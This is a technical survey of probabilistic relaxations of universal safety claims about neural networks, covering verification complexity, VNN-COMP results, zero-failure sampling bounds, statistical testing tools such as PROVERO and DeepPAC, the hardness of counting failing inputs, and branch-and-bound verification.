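# Probabilistic Relaxations of Universal Safety Claims about AI Models

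## Safety claims for every input and for almost every input

A universal safety claim about an AI model is a claim that the model behaves acceptably on every input in a specified set. A probabilistic relaxation is the weaker claim that the inputs on which the model misbehaves have a small total probability under a specified distribution. The weaker claim is of interest because a proof that a neural network never fails has to cover far more inputs than any computer could run through, and the known shortcuts become unreliable on networks much smaller than today's commercial models. Bounding how often a network fails is easier and often only requires running it on random inputs. The hard part is then choosing the distribution and deciding how to interpret the remaining failures.

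### The universal claim and its counterexamples

Let f be the model, X the set of inputs under consideration, and f(x) the output on input x. Fix a property that an output can have or lack. The universal claim is that f(x) has the property for every x in X. The failure set F consists of every x in X for which f(x) lacks the property, and a counterexample is any member of F. The claim is true exactly when F is empty.

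Other papers formulate safety claims slightly differently. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) splits a safety property into a precondition, which defines X, and a postcondition, which the output must meet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives every output a safety score and searches for the worst case, the lowest score over X. If that score is not negative, every input in X is safe.

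Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn. They proved, among other properties, that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Here X is the set of encounters with a distant intruder, and a counterexample would be one such encounter in which the network advised a turn.

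A universal safety claim covers only the inputs in the set X. In much of the literature, X is a tiny neighbourhood of one photograph, so the proof does not cover other photographs.

### Why refuting is cheap and proving is expensive

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that length and running time grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. "Does this network have a failing input?" is in NP because the failing input is itself a certificate, and checking it takes one run of the network. A question is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short certificate of this kind. "Does the property hold on every input?" is in coNP because one counterexample proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows of a short certificate for "yes" that works in general, and most complexity theorists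 expect that there is none.

Katz and colleagues proved that the search for a failing input is NP-complete, meaning that a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Their result concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z), and properties that consist of linear inequalities. The hardness half of the proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem: given a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables, can one assignment of 0s and 1s make every clause true? The network's inputs play the variables, and 1 − x plays "not x". For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3, a ReLU computes

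y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The last node adds up the n clause values. Call it a failure when the sum equals n. The network then has a failing input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

But network inputs are real numbers, so the construction also has to rule out values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add ReLUs that compute max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c) for a tiny constant c, and require the result to lie between 0 and c. This step of the printed proof is wrong, because x = 1/2 gives 0, which is allowed, and setting every variable to 1/2 makes every clause equal 1, whatever the formula. Requiring the result to equal c exactly fixes the error, since only x = 0 and x = 1 then pass. The theorem stands, and later work strengthened it. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*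 (2021) proves hardness even for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fills a gap in the argument for membership in NP by proving the polynomial bound it requires. A failing input made of real numbers can serve as a certificate only if it can be written down in polynomial length.

In practice, the difficulty is case-splitting. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, and once all of them are fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations, so each ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, has up to about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex could still handle these networks because it splits on a ReLU only when necessary, and most of the time splitting was unnecessary.

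The asymmetry between refuting and proving shapes the rules of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply the failing input, and the organisers run the network on it. A tool that reports that the property holds supplies no comparable evidence. The organisers name machine-checkable proofs for such answers as a longer-term goal.

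### How far complete verifiers reach

Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves a claim or finds a counterexample. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is probably the best public measure of what the strongest verifiers can do under a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and the competition grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

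The problems vary enormously, so these results don't show that the field is close to solved. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where each property covers small pixel changes around one fixed image. On vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters, roughly two thousand times smaller, it proved 61.5% within the limit of 100 seconds per problem. Architecture evidently matters more here than size, and so does the choice of problems, since the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easy ones. Another tool, ACT, has a perfect score on those transformers. That score deserves some caution, because the designers had also removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose tools that wrongly answer "holds".

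Ladner and colleagues also describe a harder test that used six image classifiers, all trained specifically to be easy to verify, with 10,000 properties each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, including 14% of those for one network.

The competition includes properties that cover a whole input space, but only where the space has few dimensions. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety certificate holds in every state of a control system with two to six state variables. None of these results is close to a proof about a large language model over all its prompts.

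### The relaxed claim

A reference distribution D assigns probabilities to the inputs in X. The failure probability p is the probability that an input drawn from D lies in F. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable failure probability, and the relaxed claim is p ≤ ε. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) use the equivalent requirement that the output meets its specification with probability at least η, where η = 1 − ε.

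A model with 64-bit inputs has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A machine that tested a billion per second would need about 585 years to test them all. If D is the uniform distribution and ε is 10^-6, the relaxed claim allows up to about 18 trillion failing inputs, even though one failure in a million looks like a demanding standard. A single failing input is enough to refute the universal claim, but its probability is only about 5 × 10^-20, so the two claims coincide only if ε is below that number.

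Some methods establish p ≤ ε with certainty. Wang and Tsiotras split the ReLUs into active and inactive cases, as complete verifiers do, bound the probability of each piece from above and below, and keep splitting until the total bounds show whether p ≤ ε. This works best when the probabilities of the pieces are easy to calculate, as they are for Gaussian inputs. Computing p exactly is a counting problem, at least as hard as finding one failing input. Sampling methods instead run the model on random draws, which works for any network, but the draws may be unlucky. These methods therefore also state a confidence 1 − δ, meaning that the chance of not wrongly accepting, over the tester's random draws, is at least 1 − δ. In Marzari and colleagues' formal definition, ε limits the share of wrong points in the region their algorithm returns, and δ limits the chance that this share exceeds ε.

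Confidence is a property of the testing procedure. If δ is 0.05 and a tester applies the procedure to a thousand models that all violate the tolerance, the tester should expect to pass at most about fifty of them. This does not make any particular model that passed 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how many of the tested models violate the tolerance.

### What exactly is random

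"The model fails with probability one in a million" is an ambiguous sentence, because chance can enter in at least four places.

The randomness can come from drawing the input x from D. The model is then deterministic, so an input that fails once fails every time. The p above is a probability in this sense.

Probability can also enter through noise added to the input. In randomized smoothing, as Anderson and colleagues describe it, a developer adds random noise to each input and uses the average prediction over many noisy copies as the answer. The noise is part of the new model, and this method guarantees that small changes to the input cannot alter the answer.

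Language models also add randomness because they normally sample their replies. The same prompt may produce a harmless reply once and a harmful one the next time, so "the property holds of f(x)" has no definite truth value without a convention. One option is to count a prompt as a failure if its probability of producing a harmful reply exceeds some threshold. Another is to treat the prompt and reply together as the random draw.

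Last come the tester's draws, which matter only for δ. Once the test is over they have no effect on how the model behaves.

Suppose one 64-bit model always fails on a millionth of its inputs and never on the rest, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it runs, whatever the input. If inputs are drawn uniformly, both models fail once per million runs on average. But most users of the first model could repeat their input forever without seeing a failure, while anyone who repeats an input a million times on the second has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

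### All inputs, most inputs, and the order of the words

Many safety properties involve both an input and a perturbation of it, such as sensor error or altered pixels. A claim can cover all inputs or only most, and all perturbations or only most, which gives four different claims. In the table, x is an aircraft encounter and d is a sensor error within a stated limit.

| Inputs | Perturbations | Form of the claim | Example |
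|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | for all x, for all d | In every encounter, no sensor error leads to a wrong advisory. |
| Most | All | for most x, for all d | In all but one encounter in a million, no sensor error leads to a wrong advisory. |
| All | Most | for all x, for most d | In every encounter, at most one sensor error in a million leads to a wrong advisory. |
| Most | Most | for most x, for most d | In all but one encounter in a million, at most one sensor error in a million leads to a wrong advisory. |

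For image classifiers, a claim of the form "all inputs, all perturbations" usually cannot hold. If no small change to any image could alter its label, one could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog through a series of small changes without the label changing, so the classifier would have to give every image the same label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. This claim has the form "most inputs, all perturbations", although "most" can overstate the share. One of the six classifiers in the timeout experiment labels 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0%.

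The order of the words also changes the claim. "For every perturbation, most inputs are safe" is much weaker than "most inputs are safe under every perturbation", because each perturbation may cause failures on a different small set of inputs. In the 64-bit model, suppose a perturbation can flip up to five chosen bits, which allows about 8.3 million different perturbations. Applying any one of them to a uniformly random input gives another uniformly random input, so it causes a failure with probability p, at most one in a million. But if eighteen trillion failing inputs are scattered at random, only about one input in 4,000 is safe under every perturbation.

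Claims of the form "most inputs, most perturbations" are the easiest to test, since a tester can draw both at random and count failures. The joint failure probability does not determine how failures are distributed across inputs, but it limits how many inputs can have a high failure rate. If the joint failure probability is 10^-6, at most one input in a thousand can have a perturbation failure rate above one in a thousand, because otherwise the average would exceed 10^-6.

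### A property that a machine can check

All of these methods, exact or statistical, require a property that a computer can evaluate without human help. A tester who draws millions of inputs cannot read every output, and a verifier needs the property as a formula.

For the networks in the competition, this means inequalities between output numbers, and even these leave some borderline cases unclear. Because computers round numbers, two programs can run the same network on the same input and get outputs on opposite sides of a boundary. For 2026, the organisers chose one reference program to decide such cases and created a separate category for counterexamples that miss the output condition by no more than 10^-4.

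The problem is much worse for language. The competition's safeNLP benchmark covers medical queries and chatbots that should disclose that they are machines. The verifiers prove only that a two-layer classifier assigns one label to every point in a box of 30-dimensional vectors. The box encloses the encodings of several rewordings of a sentence, but the proof does not show that it contains the encoding of every rewording that matters.

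Tests of free-form replies usually rely on an automatic judge, whose mistakes distort the measured failure probability. Suppose the true failure probability is 10^-6 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. A million draws then produce about a thousand false alarms and, on average, one real failure. If the judge instead raises no false alarms but misses half of the harmful replies, the measured failure probability is half the true one.

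## What failure-free testing proves about the failure probability

Suppose a tester has a reliable automatic check, draws a few million inputs at random from the reference distribution, and sees the model pass on every one. This does not prove the universal claim, because the model may still fail on inputs the tester did not draw. But it does limit how common failures can be, and a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate that limit.

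### The zero-failure bound

Each draw passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p exceeds the tolerance ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^n. A tester who wants the chance of wrongly accepting to be at most δ therefore needs (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which means

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

Since −ln(1 − ε) is slightly larger than ε, ln(1/δ)/ε draws always suffice. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the rule of thumb is 3/ε draws.

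For the 64-bit model, a tolerance of 10^-6 requires about 3 million draws, and a tolerance of 10^-9 requires about 3 billion. The machine that would need 585 years to test every input would finish the first test in three milliseconds and the second in three seconds. The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs or the size of the network.

Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra draws than tightening the tolerance. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence increases the number of draws needed from 3 million to 13.8 million, while making the tolerance a thousand times smaller requires a thousand times as many draws.

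The same formula shows why sampling is an impractical way to establish the universal claim. Ruling out a single failing input among 2^64 at 95% confidence would take about 5.5 × 10^19 draws, which is three times the number of inputs. Testing each input once would take fewer tests and give certainty.

### Runs with some failures

A zero-failure test can reject a good model. A model with p = 10^-7 has one-tenth of the failure probability the tolerance allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million draws. A tester can make such rejections less likely by allowing a few failures and drawing more inputs.

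The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution to bound the failure probability p when some draws fail. After k failures in n draws, its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. Setting k = 0 gives the zero-failure bound.

| Failures allowed | Draws needed for ε = 10^-6 at 95% confidence | Chance that a model with p = 10^-7 passes |
|---|---|---|
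| 0 | 3.00 million | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 97% |
| 10 | 16.96 million | over 99.99% |

The tester has to choose a row before the run. Someone who plans for zero failures, sees one, and then extends the run to 4.74 million draws gives a bad model two chances to pass. For a model just over the tolerance, the probability of wrongly passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Sequential tests, which decide after each draw whether to continue, are designed to account for this.

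The two-sided version of the interval also has a lower end and allots δ/2 to each side. Ten failures in 3 million draws give a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.1 failures per million, which is good evidence that the model's failure probability exceeds a tolerance of one per million.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a different problem, estimating p to within ±t whatever p is, which takes ln(2/δ)/(2t²) draws. For ±0.01 at 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 draws. Because the number of draws grows as 1/t², ±10^-6 would take 1.8 trillion, about 600,000 times as many as the zero-failure test. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that p is tiny, and importance sampling and splitting can estimate tiny probabilities with far fewer draws.

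### Probably approximately correct

Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee PAC, for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, which allows for unlucky draws, and "approximately correct" to the tolerance ε, which allows for some remaining failures.

The phrase "probably approximately correct" comes from learning theory, where it describes a rule learned from examples. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, point out that a failure-free test can be described the same way. The rule is that the network never errs in the region, and the test bounds how often that rule is wrong. They consider this rule a very weak description of the network and propose a richer one.

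### Testing neural networks this way

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. The reference distribution is usually uniform over all small changes to one image, and a failure is a change that alters the label.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that runs the network without needing access to its weights. The user chooses a threshold θ and a slack η. PROVERO returns "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p exceeds θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating p directly with a slack of 0.001 and 99% confidence would take over 55 million draws. PROVERO starts with coarser tests that need few draws, and moves to finer ones only if those are inconclusive. With a threshold of 0.1 and a true p of 0.3, it needs 4,246 draws to return "no".

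Baluta and colleagues ran it on 38 networks, five of them large image classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. Fewer than 5% of cases on the smaller networks and fewer than 2% on the large ones ended without an answer. ERAN, a conventional verifier, timed out on all five large networks.

How much a "yes" rules out depends heavily on the slack. One setting for the smaller networks had a threshold of 0.0001 and a slack of 0.001, so a "yes" ruled out only failure probabilities above 0.0011, eleven times the threshold. PROVERO used about 80,000 draws on average at this setting, although 4,200 failure-free draws would have ruled out the same values with the same confidence. The extra draws make PROVERO less likely to reject a network that meets the threshold. A network with p exactly at the threshold would fail the 4,200-draw test about a third of the time, but PROVERO would reject it at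 most 1% of the time.

Li and colleagues compared PROVERO with their own tool, DeepPAC, on 12 networks that classify handwritten digits. For each image, they searched for the largest change in pixel values at which each tool still certified the label. The largest change PROVERO certified was mostly above 100 on a scale of 255, even though a standard attack had found smaller changes that altered the label. The two results are compatible, although Li and colleagues count this against PROVERO, because PROVERO certifies that failures are rare among random changes and the attack shows only that some failures exist.

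DeepPAC also draws random changes, but it records the scores behind each label as well as whether the label was right. It fits a linear function to the difference between a wrong label's score and the right one's, and measures the fit's largest error, λ, on the sample. The network passes if the linear function plus λ stays below zero over the whole region. This is easy to check because a linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. DeepPAC's results mostly fell between the change that ERAN could prove safe and the change at which the attack succeeded.

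That makes DeepPAC the better predictor of attacks, but its formal guarantee for the network is no stronger. The fit may be off by more than λ on a share ε of the region, and that share may contain the inputs an attacker wants. Li and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so the guarantee allows the network to fail on one random change in a hundred.

The bound on λ comes from the scenario approach, a technique from control engineering. An engineer who needs a constraint to hold in infinitely many cases imposes it on only a random sample of them and solves the resulting problem. If the problem is convex and has d adjustable numbers, (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d) sampled cases ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the solution violates the constraint in at most a fraction ε of cases.

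*Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) applies this with d = 1. It finds the largest number r such that, on every sampled input, the right label's score exceeds a given wrong label's by at least r. This r is the smallest margin in the sample, and the network passes if it is not negative, meaning that no draw failed. At ε = 10^-6 and 95% confidence, the general theorem requires 8 million draws, while the zero-failure bound requires 3 million.

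They compared their method with PROVEN, which, as Wang and Tsiotras explain, uses linear bounds on the network to reach certain but often overly cautious conclusions. On ReLU digit classifiers, the sampling method certified noise ranges 620% to 4,300% larger at the same failure probability. PROVEN's loose bounds seem to be the main reason, since the gap was much smaller on purely linear classifiers, where those bounds are exact. However, each certificate covers confusion with only one randomly chosen wrong digit, which is a weaker guarantee than that the label is right.

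The most recent method in this line, by Marzari and colleagues, searches for regions of the input space where a property holds. It draws 20,000 inputs, grows decision trees on the results, and takes as a candidate every box-shaped leaf in which all draws passed. It then tests each candidate with new draws and keeps it only if all of them pass. The zero-failure bound requires 1,379 draws to establish with 99.9% confidence that the property holds in at least 99.5% of a box. On the hardest of their control tasks, the method covered 90% of the region where the property holds with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and the property failed in 0.3% of the covered volume. PREMAP, which makes no such errors, reached 78.7% with 1,002 pieces in 656 seconds.

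### When the guarantee fails

The derivation multiplied n probabilities, which is valid only if the draws are independent. Three million frames of driving video, in sequences of a thousand near-identical images, provide only about 3,000 independent draws and support a tolerance of 10^-3 at best. Baluta and colleagues allow networks that use randomness internally, provided that no run depends on earlier runs. A chatbot that remembers past conversations would violate this condition.

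The pass/fail check also has to be right. If it misses a random half of all failures, 3 million passes only support p ≤ 2 × 10^-6. If it never recognises some kind of failure, no number of passes can bound the probability of that kind. The guarantee also no longer holds if the inputs in actual use follow a different distribution from the test inputs.

Finally, the model must not depend on the draws, and this is the easiest condition to violate by accident. Suppose the 64-bit model has p = 10^-5, so that 3 million draws produce about 30 failures. The developer patches exactly those inputs and reruns the same sample. Every draw now passes, but p has fallen by less than one part in a trillion. The patch guaranteed this clean run, which would have had a probability of about 10^-13 for a model with the same p chosen independently of the sample.

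Real fixes usually generalise to some extent, but the old sample can't show how far. Marzari and colleagues measured what happens when their method reuses the draws that produced the boxes instead of taking new ones. On two of the three control tasks, the error rose from 0.3% to about 3.5%, seven times the 0.5% they allowed. On the third it hardly changed. Even their full algorithm accepts a box without new draws if the box already contains enough old ones. The proof doesn't justify this exception, because the box only became a candidate if those draws had passed.

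*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (2020) is a subtler case. Anderson and Sojoudi fit an ellipse around a small network's outputs and check that it lies in the safe region. The ellipse has three adjustable numbers, two for its centre and one for its size, so the scenario theorem requires 291 draws at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-5. But they take the ellipse's shape from the spread of the same 291 outputs, and the theorem does not account for that choice. Their conclusion that the network is safe still holds, since 110 failure-free draws would have been enough to support it, but the claim that the ellipse contains at least 90% of outputs is unproven.

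Drawing a new sample after every fix solves most of the problem, but each new test is another chance to pass by luck. If every version of a model has a failure probability just over the tolerance, fourteen tests at 95% confidence give a 51% chance of at least one wrong pass. Dividing δ by the number of planned tests corrects for this, and PROVERO does so internally. With twenty planned tests, each test then needs 6 million draws instead of 3 million.

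One sample can even serve all twenty tests without weakening the guarantee further, as long as the developer learns only that a version failed, not which inputs it failed on. Each new version then depends on the sample only through the fact that earlier versions failed, so the whole sequence of versions is fixed in advance. But a developer who can't see the failures will have a hard time fixing them.

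### From confidence to probability

To convert confidence in the procedure into a probability that a particular model meets the tolerance, the tester needs a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what they believed about p before the test.

With a prior that treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability that p exceeds ε after n passes is (1 − ε)^(n+1). This almost exactly matches the 5% from the zero-failure bound, but the agreement depends on the prior. Suppose 99 of every 100 models submitted for testing have a failure probability just over 10^-6, and the hundredth never fails. After 3 million draws, about 5 of the 99 bad models pass along with the good one, so a model that passed still has an 83% chance of being bad.

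Under the uniform prior, the probability that n passes in a row will be followed by n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A clean record therefore gives little assurance about a period of use much longer than the test, unless there were other reasons to expect a very low failure rate.

### What a third party can check

Anyone who has a complete formal proof can check it without trusting its author. A log of 3 million passes is weaker evidence, because an auditor can rerun the logged inputs and confirm that the model passes on them, but cannot tell from the log whether the inputs were drawn at random. The developer may have left out the failures, or tried many random seeds and kept one that produced no failures. If the failure probability p is 2 × 10^-6, about one seed in 400 gives 3 million passes without a failure.

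There are two ways to avoid this problem. The developer can freeze the model and then take the seed from a public source of randomness, so that anyone can regenerate the draws. Or the auditor can draw new inputs and repeat the test, which takes as much computation as the original. Repeating the test doesn't require the model's weights, which is an advantage over most proofs about neural networks.

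### The cost in the physical world

Safety engineers made this argument long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Flight-critical components of commercial aircraft should fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 in a ten-hour flight. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free test flights, or 3.4 million years on a single test rig. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at this level. They also found that models that extrapolate from a program's improving failure record still require excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini argued in the same year that testing cannot validate software at such high levels of dependability.

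According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, even though it also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Feasibility in these cases depends largely on how long each test takes. Baluta and colleagues report about 0.003 seconds per draw on their large image classifiers. At that speed, 3 million draws take two and a half hours on one machine, and 3 billion take about 104 days, which is slow but feasible. The 1993 conclusion therefore applies mainly to systems whose tests must run in real time.

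*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the zero-failure bound gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the plan allows for one fatality, the distance rises to 435 million miles. In both cases the software must stay the same throughout, because miles driven by an earlier version are tests of a different model.

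## How hard it is to compute the failure probability

The zero-failure test takes the same number of runs for any network and any input space, which makes the relaxed claim much easier to check than the universal one. But small changes to the question about p can make answering it as hard as checking the universal claim, or harder.

### Questions that sampling can and cannot settle

The problem is easy because the zero-failure test only has to distinguish models with p = 0 from models with p > ε, and may give either result for models in between.

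A method that could always decide correctly whether p ≤ ε, for any ε and with no leeway, could also be used to compute p exactly, which is the hardest task in the table. The 64-bit model has between 0 and 2^64 failing inputs. A tester could check whether p is at most 1/2, then whether it is at most 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and keep halving the range. After 65 answers, only one possible number of failing inputs would remain.

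| Question about p | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is p zero, or is it above 10^-6? | 3 million runs at 95% confidence, for any network |
| What is p to within ±0.01? | 18,400 runs at 95% confidence, for any network |
| Is p exactly zero? | The universal claim again: coNP-complete |
| What is p to within a factor of two? | NP-hard |
| What is p exactly? | #P-hard |

The second row is an additive estimate, which has an error of fixed size. It takes little compute but is too coarse to distinguish a failure probability of 10^-6 from one of 10^-3. For rare failures, a tester would prefer a relative estimate, whose error is proportional to the failure probability p.

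### Counting the failing inputs

An NP question asks whether a certificate exists. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting questions, which ask how many certificates exist. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every question in #P.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Given a list of which workers can do which jobs, a computer can quickly find a way to give every worker a different job, if one exists. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting all such assignments is #P-complete, meaning it is both in #P and #P-hard. Seinosuke Toda later showed that a fast way to count exactly would also give a fast way to solve every problem built from a fixed number of alternating "for all" and "there exists" conditions, a class that extends well beyond NP.

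Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that counting a network's failing inputs is #P-complete, assuming that the inputs lie on a finite grid, as they do on any real computer. The proof reuses the 3-SAT network of Katz and colleagues, which has a failing input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. If each input coordinate must be 0 or 1, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one failing input rather than possibly many. Counting the failing inputs is then the same as counting the satisfying assignments, which is #P-complete. Dividing the number of failing inputs by the total number of inputs gives the failure probability p under the uniform distribution, so computing p is #P-hard too.

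Their exact algorithm uses a complete verifier to check whether a region contains a failing input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took between three and four hours. With five inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours.

These hardness results apply to worst-case networks, so computing p may be easier for the networks people train. Some researchers estimate p from a network's internals, but without proof that the estimate is right.

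### Estimates within a constant factor

Suppose a fast method always gives an estimate between p/2 and 2p. The estimate would be zero if p is zero and positive if even one input fails, so it would reveal whether the network has a failing input, which is the NP-complete question. The same holds for a factor of a million. The problem would stay hard even if the method could be wrong a third of the time, because a tester could run it repeatedly and take the majority answer on whether p is zero. That would solve NP problems quickly with a negligible chance of error, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

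Sampling can estimate p to within a given relative error when p is not too small, but the number of runs needed grows as p shrinks. Estimating a failure probability of 10^-6 to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 380 million runs, and estimating one of 10^-9 takes a thousand times as many.

Larry Stockmeyer's work on approximate counting in the 1980s shows that relative estimation is not much harder than finding a single failure. The usual modern form of his result assumes an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that instantly answers questions such as "does any input in this set fail?" With such an oracle, a randomized algorithm can estimate the number of failing inputs to within any fixed factor in polynomial time.

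The algorithm adds random parity conditions on the input, such as "bits 3, 17 and 40 contain an even number of ones". Each condition removes about half of the remaining failing inputs. If p is 10^-6, the 64-bit model has about 2^44 failing inputs, so some will almost certainly remain after 40 conditions and probably none will remain after 50. The number of conditions needed to remove them all gives the order of magnitude of p, and repeating the procedure makes the estimate more reliable.

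A complete verifier could in principle serve as the oracle and measure failure probabilities that sampling would never detect. But most verifiers work by ruling out large regions of the input space at once, and a parity condition almost never rules out a large region because the inputs that satisfy it are scattered across the whole space.

Marzari and colleagues' CountingProVe algorithm uses a related idea. It draws a sample of failing inputs, cuts the region at their median, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until it can quickly count the remaining failing inputs exactly. After s cuts, it multiplies the count by 2^s. Each failing input is kept at each cut with probability one half, wherever the cut falls, so the scaled count is right on average.

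To get a lower bound on the failure probability p, the algorithm multiplies the result of each run by 2^-β. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, a single scaled result exceeds p with probability at most 2^-β. The smallest of t independent scaled results exceeds p with probability at most 2^(-βt), which is below 1% for β = 0.02 and t = 350. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on p.

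After four hours, the computation put the failure probability of one ACAS Xu network between 2.35% and 5.22%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,000 random runs would give an equally narrow interval with the same confidence.

The procedure compares no better with the zero-failure test when the tolerance is small. Even if every input is safe, it finds a safe share of only 2^-β on average, which is 98.6% at these settings, so it normally can't rule out a p of 1.4%. With β small enough to reach a tolerance ε, the procedure needs as many repetitions as the zero-failure test needs draws, and each repetition takes far more computation than a draw.

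### Branch and bound

All the sampling methods have a chance δ of giving a wrong answer. Most theorists expect that some deterministic method can match them on every network, because they doubt that randomness adds much to what computers can do efficiently, but this is unproven and nobody has found such a method. The known methods for bounding p with certainty therefore use branch and bound, which can take exponential time.

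*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives a clear version, which works as follows in terms of the failure probability.

1. Treat the whole input region as one undecided piece. At this point p could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Take the undecided piece with the largest probability and compute a range that contains the network's output on every input in it.
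3. If the range shows that the whole piece is safe, subtract its probability from the upper bound on p. If it shows that the whole piece fails, add its probability to the lower bound.
4. If the range shows neither, cut the piece in two and return to step 2.

The relaxed claim is proved once the upper bound is at most ε, and refuted once the lower bound exceeds ε. Anyone who doubts the result can recheck the pieces one by one, without trusting that someone drew inputs at random.

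### A network with two inputs

Let x1 and x2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 8. The network has two ReLUs,

a = max(0, x1 + x2 − 8) and b = max(0, x1 − x2),

and its output is y = 4.5 − a + b. It fails when y is negative.

Interval arithmetic computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities it depends on. Over the whole region, a and b each lie between 0 and 8, so y lies between −3.5 and 12.5. That range is too wide to classify the whole region as safe or failing. Splitting both input ranges at 4 divides the region into four squares, each with probability 1/4.

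| x1 | x2 | a | b | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 to 4 | 4.5 to 8.5 | safe |
| 4 to 8 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 | 0.5 to 12.5 | safe |
| 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0.5 to 4.5 | safe |
| 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 4 | −3.5 to 8.5 | undecided |

Three quarters of the region is safe, so p is at most 25%. Cutting the last square into four shows that one more piece is safe, which lowers the upper bound to 3/16, or 18.75%. Cutting the remaining three squares into twelve, each with probability 1/64, gives three safe squares, two that fail everywhere and seven undecided. So p is between 2/64 (3.1%) and 9/64 (14.1%). The true value is 7.2%.

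Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the crude bounds. The square with x1 between 6 and 8 and x2 between 4 and 6 contains no failures, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the output there. This bound combines a = 6 with b = 0, although a reaches 6 only at the corner (8, 6), where b is 2.

Linear bound propagation avoids this mistake by bounding the output with linear functions of the inputs. CROWN, the version most recent tools use, would settle this square at once, because both ReLUs are active there and so y = 12.5 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.5.

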